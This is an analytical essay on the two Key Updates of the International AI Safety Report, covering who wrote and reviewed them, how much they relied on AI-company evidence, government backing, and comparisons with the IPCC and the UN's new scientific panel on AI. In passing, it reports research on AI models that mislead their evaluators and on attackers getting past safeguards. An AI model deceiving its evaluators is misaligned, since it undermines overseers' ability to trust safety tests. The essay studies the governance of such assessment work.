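An assessment needs more than good timing to be effective. In a 2003 paper on knowledge systems for sustainable development, David Cash and colleagues described three qualities that matter to decision-makers. Salience means the information bears on the choices they face, which includes arriving in time. Credibility means the evidence and arguments are scientifically sound. Legitimacy means the people concerned see the process as fair, unbiased and respectful of their differing values and interests. Cash and colleagues found that efforts to raise one quality often lower another.

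The Key Updates were fairly credible for such short reports, although they received much less review than the full editions. Their legitimacy was weaker because no government had to agree to the text.

### Who wrote and reviewed them

Bengio had final responsibility for both Updates, and Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl led the writing. Most of the other writers came from universities and research institutes. The 23 senior advisers held very different views. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have warned that people could lose control of AI, and Arvind Narayanan, who has argued that AI is a "normal technology". The secretariat consisted of staff from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded. The British government published both documents.

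The Expert Advisory Panel had a small role, which Bengio describes in the First Key Update as "technical feedback only". That update also has a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of the chair, any individual writer or adviser, or any government that supported it. The Second Key Update softens this to "does not necessarily represent", which makes more sense because the first wording implied that Bengio, the chair, did not share the views in a report he was responsible for.

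The outside review was also small compared with that of the 2026 edition, as the contributors and reviewers listed in each document show.

| | First Key Update | Second Key Update | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers, including lead writers | 18 | 13 | more than 30 |
| Senior advisers | 23 | 23 | 24 |
| Civil society reviewers | none named | none named | 30 organisations |
| Industry reviewers | none named | none named | 18 organisations |
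| Individual outside reviewers | 5 | 3 | 71 |

The 2026 edition is about nine times as long as the Second Key Update, but it had about 40 times as many named outside reviewers. If the acknowledgements are complete, AI companies had no formal chance to soften what the Updates reported about them. The team also lacked review from the people most likely to notice an error about a company's models, and from civil society groups that might have asked different questions.

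Neither Update gives the number of comments, their content or the writers' responses. The IPCC published comment counts for SR1.5 and had review editors check the authors' responses. An outsider cannot tell whether the advisory panel's feedback changed any finding in the Updates, or whether a panel member objected to one. Bengio and colleagues are hardly more specific about the 2026 edition, saying that the writers considered feedback and incorporated it "where appropriate".

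Because so few people were involved, some writers assessed their own research. The Second Key Update cites a single paper for its overall judgement that safeguards for open-weight models are immature. The paper's lead author, Stephen Casper, was in the Update's writing group and is an author of at least 12 of its 175 references. The First Key Update's discussion of models that mislead their evaluators draws partly on a study by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. One of that Update's writers works at Apollo, and Apollo's head, Marius Hobbhahn, co-authored the study and was one of the Update's five outside reviewers.

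None of this proves bias. Specialists in a narrow field have usually written its main papers, and IPCC authors cite their own work too. The First Key Update also cites Summerfield and colleagues' critique of research on AI deception. But the process needs someone responsible for checking that the writers treat rival work fairly, and neither Update names anyone in that role.

### Evidence from AI companies

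Both Updates mark a reference with an asterisk if an AI company published it. They also mark preprints, which are papers released before peer review, if at least half of the authors work for AI companies. By this measure, 44 of the First Key Update's 168 references (26%) and 40 of the Second's 175 (23%) came from AI companies.

The true shares are somewhat higher. Three references in the First Key Update lack an asterisk even though Google or Anthropic published them, and including them raises the share to 28%. The rule also leaves out company research that has passed peer review. DeepSeek's paper on its R1 reasoning model has an asterisk in the First Key Update, which cites the preprint, but not in the Second, which cites the version in *Nature*. Peer review is a good reason to trust the paper's methods more, but it doesn't change DeepSeek's commercial interest in the results.

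These percentages matter less than which findings depend on company evidence. To support its statement that AI could soon help people develop biological weapons, the First Key Update cites five documents, all from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. It then cites independent evidence, including a test in which models outperformed 94% of expert virologists at troubleshooting laboratory procedures. The Second Key Update's chart of how often attackers get past safeguards uses success rates that the developers reported themselves. A government that wanted to check a company's safety claims independently would therefore find that much of the evidence came from that company.

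Bengio's team had few alternatives to company sources, because often only the developer can test a model before its release. Leaving out those sources would have made the Updates less current and removed some of their most important findings.

An asterisk also does not mean that a source presents AI favourably. The study by Apple researchers showing that reasoning models fail above a certain level of complexity has one, as does the analysis suggesting that models had memorised SWE-bench problems. The labels are useful for seeing who produced the evidence, but they cannot replace independent replication. The First Key Update acknowledges that many studies of biological risk have been neither replicated nor peer reviewed.

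### What government backing meant

In their opinion piece on the First Key Update, Bengio and colleagues wrote that it had the "backing of 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD". Each of these had nominated a member of the advisory panel. The nominations show support for having such a report, but the disclaimer means they can't be read as agreement with the findings. The online record of the Second Key Update could also mislead readers about who agreed with the findings. It lists 69 authors because it includes the panel members and senior advisers, but only Bengio and 13 others had writing roles.

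Line-by-line approval would have given governments a larger stake in the Key Updates. A government finds it harder to dismiss a sentence it has argued over and accepted, although approval did not prevent SR1.5's cool reception in Katowice.

It would also have taken too long. SR1.5 took four months just to go from the final government draft to approval, about three times the 41 days between the two Key Updates. The text would probably have been weaker too. Delegates who cut investment figures from SR1.5 might well have objected to the Second Key Update's criticism of companies' voluntary commitments. Expert control let the team publish such findings quickly and plainly, but it left every government free to ignore them.

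This kind of backing can be fragile. The United States had a member on the panel for the January 2025 edition, but it is not among the 29 countries that Bengio and colleagues list for the 2026 edition. They give the same number on Bengio's website for the nations that nominated a member, so the list was not shortened. The two Updates give a total of 30 countries without naming them, so they do not show whether the United States was still taking part in late 2025.

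The absence of the United States matters more than most countries' absence would, because nine of the 12 companies that the Second Key Update lists as having safety frameworks are American or American-owned. China, the other leading developer of AI, did nominate a member for the 2026 edition.

### Whether the Updates framed safety too technically

Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology raised a different kind of objection in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the first full edition. Dobbe works in system safety, which has studied accidents involving software for decades. It treats safety as a property of a whole system, including the people who use a technology, the organisation that runs it and the rules they follow. Dobbe argued that the first edition recognised the need for this approach but still treated safety mainly as a technical problem in AI models,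 with social and organisational measures added on.

The objection fits the first half of the Second Key Update well. That half describes safeguards in training, deployment and monitoring after release, and illustrates them with a "Swiss cheese" diagram, in which each layer of defence covers the holes in the others. Researchers in system safety have long criticised this picture because it makes the layers look independent. A company under pressure to release a model early, for example, might cut back on training safeguards, testing and monitoring at once. The diagram's fourth layer is society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, but the Update leaves that subject for the 2026 edition.

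The second half fits the objection less well, since it covers company policies, incident reporting and government rules. It also discusses safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe and are already used in aviation and nuclear engineering. The Update points out that even leading companies often have no way to connect real incidents to their safety documents, which is close to Dobbe's concern. The First Key Update also covers more than the models, with sections on emotional dependence on AI companions and on jobs.

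Dobbe's criticism applies to the Updates only in part, and mostly concerns their legitimacy. A technical framing can leave out the concerns of people who encounter AI as patients, workers or tenants without making the findings wrong. Dobbe was one of the 71 individual reviewers of the 2026 edition, so the team did at least seek out one of its critics.

### Reception and use

Official support is clearest for the full editions. A British and an Indian minister each wrote a foreword to the 2026 edition, and the British minister announced that the India summit would showcase it. Bengio wrote the only foreword in the Updates.

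Australia's industry department published a web page for the 2026 edition, like those for the two Updates, and named the Australian panel member and reviewers on it. But putting a report online is weaker evidence of use than citing it in a bill or a parliamentary inquiry.

Counting citations would understate the Updates' influence. The 2026 edition repeated many of their findings, so officials writing after February had good reason to cite that newer, fuller document instead. Before February, officials mainly used the Updates to prepare for the summit, and they rarely publish what they read for that purpose.

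Press coverage shows a similar difference. The AI news site Transformer carried the team's own opinion piece about the First Key Update. For the 2026 edition, it published an interview with the chair (*Yoshua Bengio*), and the German technology site heise online ran a news story (*AI Safety Report 2026*). These are only a few examples, but a full edition published just before a summit is an easier story for journalists than an interim report.

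The 2026 edition supports the Updates' main findings. Its list of key developments since January 2025 again includes progress in mathematics, precautionary safeguards against biological misuse and the 12 companies with safety frameworks. The First Key Update attributes progress to new training techniques in its highlights and explains only in its main text that building larger models still matters, whereas the 2026 edition includes both points in its list. However, Clare and Prunkl led the writing of all three documents, so the agreement is not independent confirmation.

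### A route through the United Nations

Some researchers doubted from the start that one process could be both quick and widely accepted. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, proposed two processes. In the first, the United Nations would produce broad periodic assessments with deep involvement from its member states. These would be slow but could win political acceptance. In the second, independent scientists would publish a yearly report on the risks of advanced AI.

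Separate reports would spare the scientists a slow negotiation, but a government that disliked one report could quote the other. Scott Singer and Kwan Yee Ng, who helped write the paper, later joined the writing group of the 2026 edition, so their case for an expert-led report is not quite an outside view.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposes a way for a single UN panel to have both qualities. Its working groups would publish reports twice a year, plus extra ones on timely topics. They would release each report as a preliminary draft as soon as they approved it, then publish a final version after consulting a committee of experts. An advisory council could review the yearly report and add footnotes, which would make disagreement visible without delaying the text. The International AI Safety Report could adopt something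 similar for its own panel.

The UN adopted a simpler design in August 2025, without a vote. The General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created a panel of 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity for three years. They produce one summary report a year, in time for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and "thematic briefs" whenever they consider them necessary. These briefs are the closest UN equivalent to a Key Update. The panel's co-chairs also discuss its work with the General Assembly up to twice a year. The panel's mandate excludes military AI.

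The UN's rules on independence are stricter than anything in the two Updates. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, and members must keep doing so after their appointment. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer. The Updates list each contributor's affiliation but include no declarations of interest.

According to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*, the Assembly chose the panel's members from more than 2,600 candidates, for terms starting in February 2026. They include experts from Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde and Saint Kitts and Nevis, which have no members on the International AI Safety Report's panel.

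The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report about five months after its members' terms began. The panel had full discretion over the content, and describes the report as a "broad consensus" in which no member has to endorse every point. The report does not represent the views of the UN or any government.

Governments therefore appointed the authors and gave them a mandate, but did not approve what they wrote. This gives the UN panel wider backing than the Key Updates had, but its way of working is much closer to theirs than to the IPCC's. The panel also differs from the Carnegie proposal, which called for member states to be deeply involved in the UN's assessment. Several people who worked on the Updates are on the UN panel, among them Bengio, the senior advisers Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, and Balaraman Ravindran from the Expert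 Advisory Panel.

The United States does not support the panel, despite the UN's backing. An American representative quoted by the Inquirer said "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence, and criticised the selection of members as not transparent. Two Americans, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, sit on the panel but do not represent their government. According to the panel, the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers.

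The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI plans to use its thematic briefs for fast-moving issues. According to the panel's *Preliminary Report* web page, its next yearly report is due in time for the second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027. The General Assembly may then reconsider the panel's mandate during its eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027.
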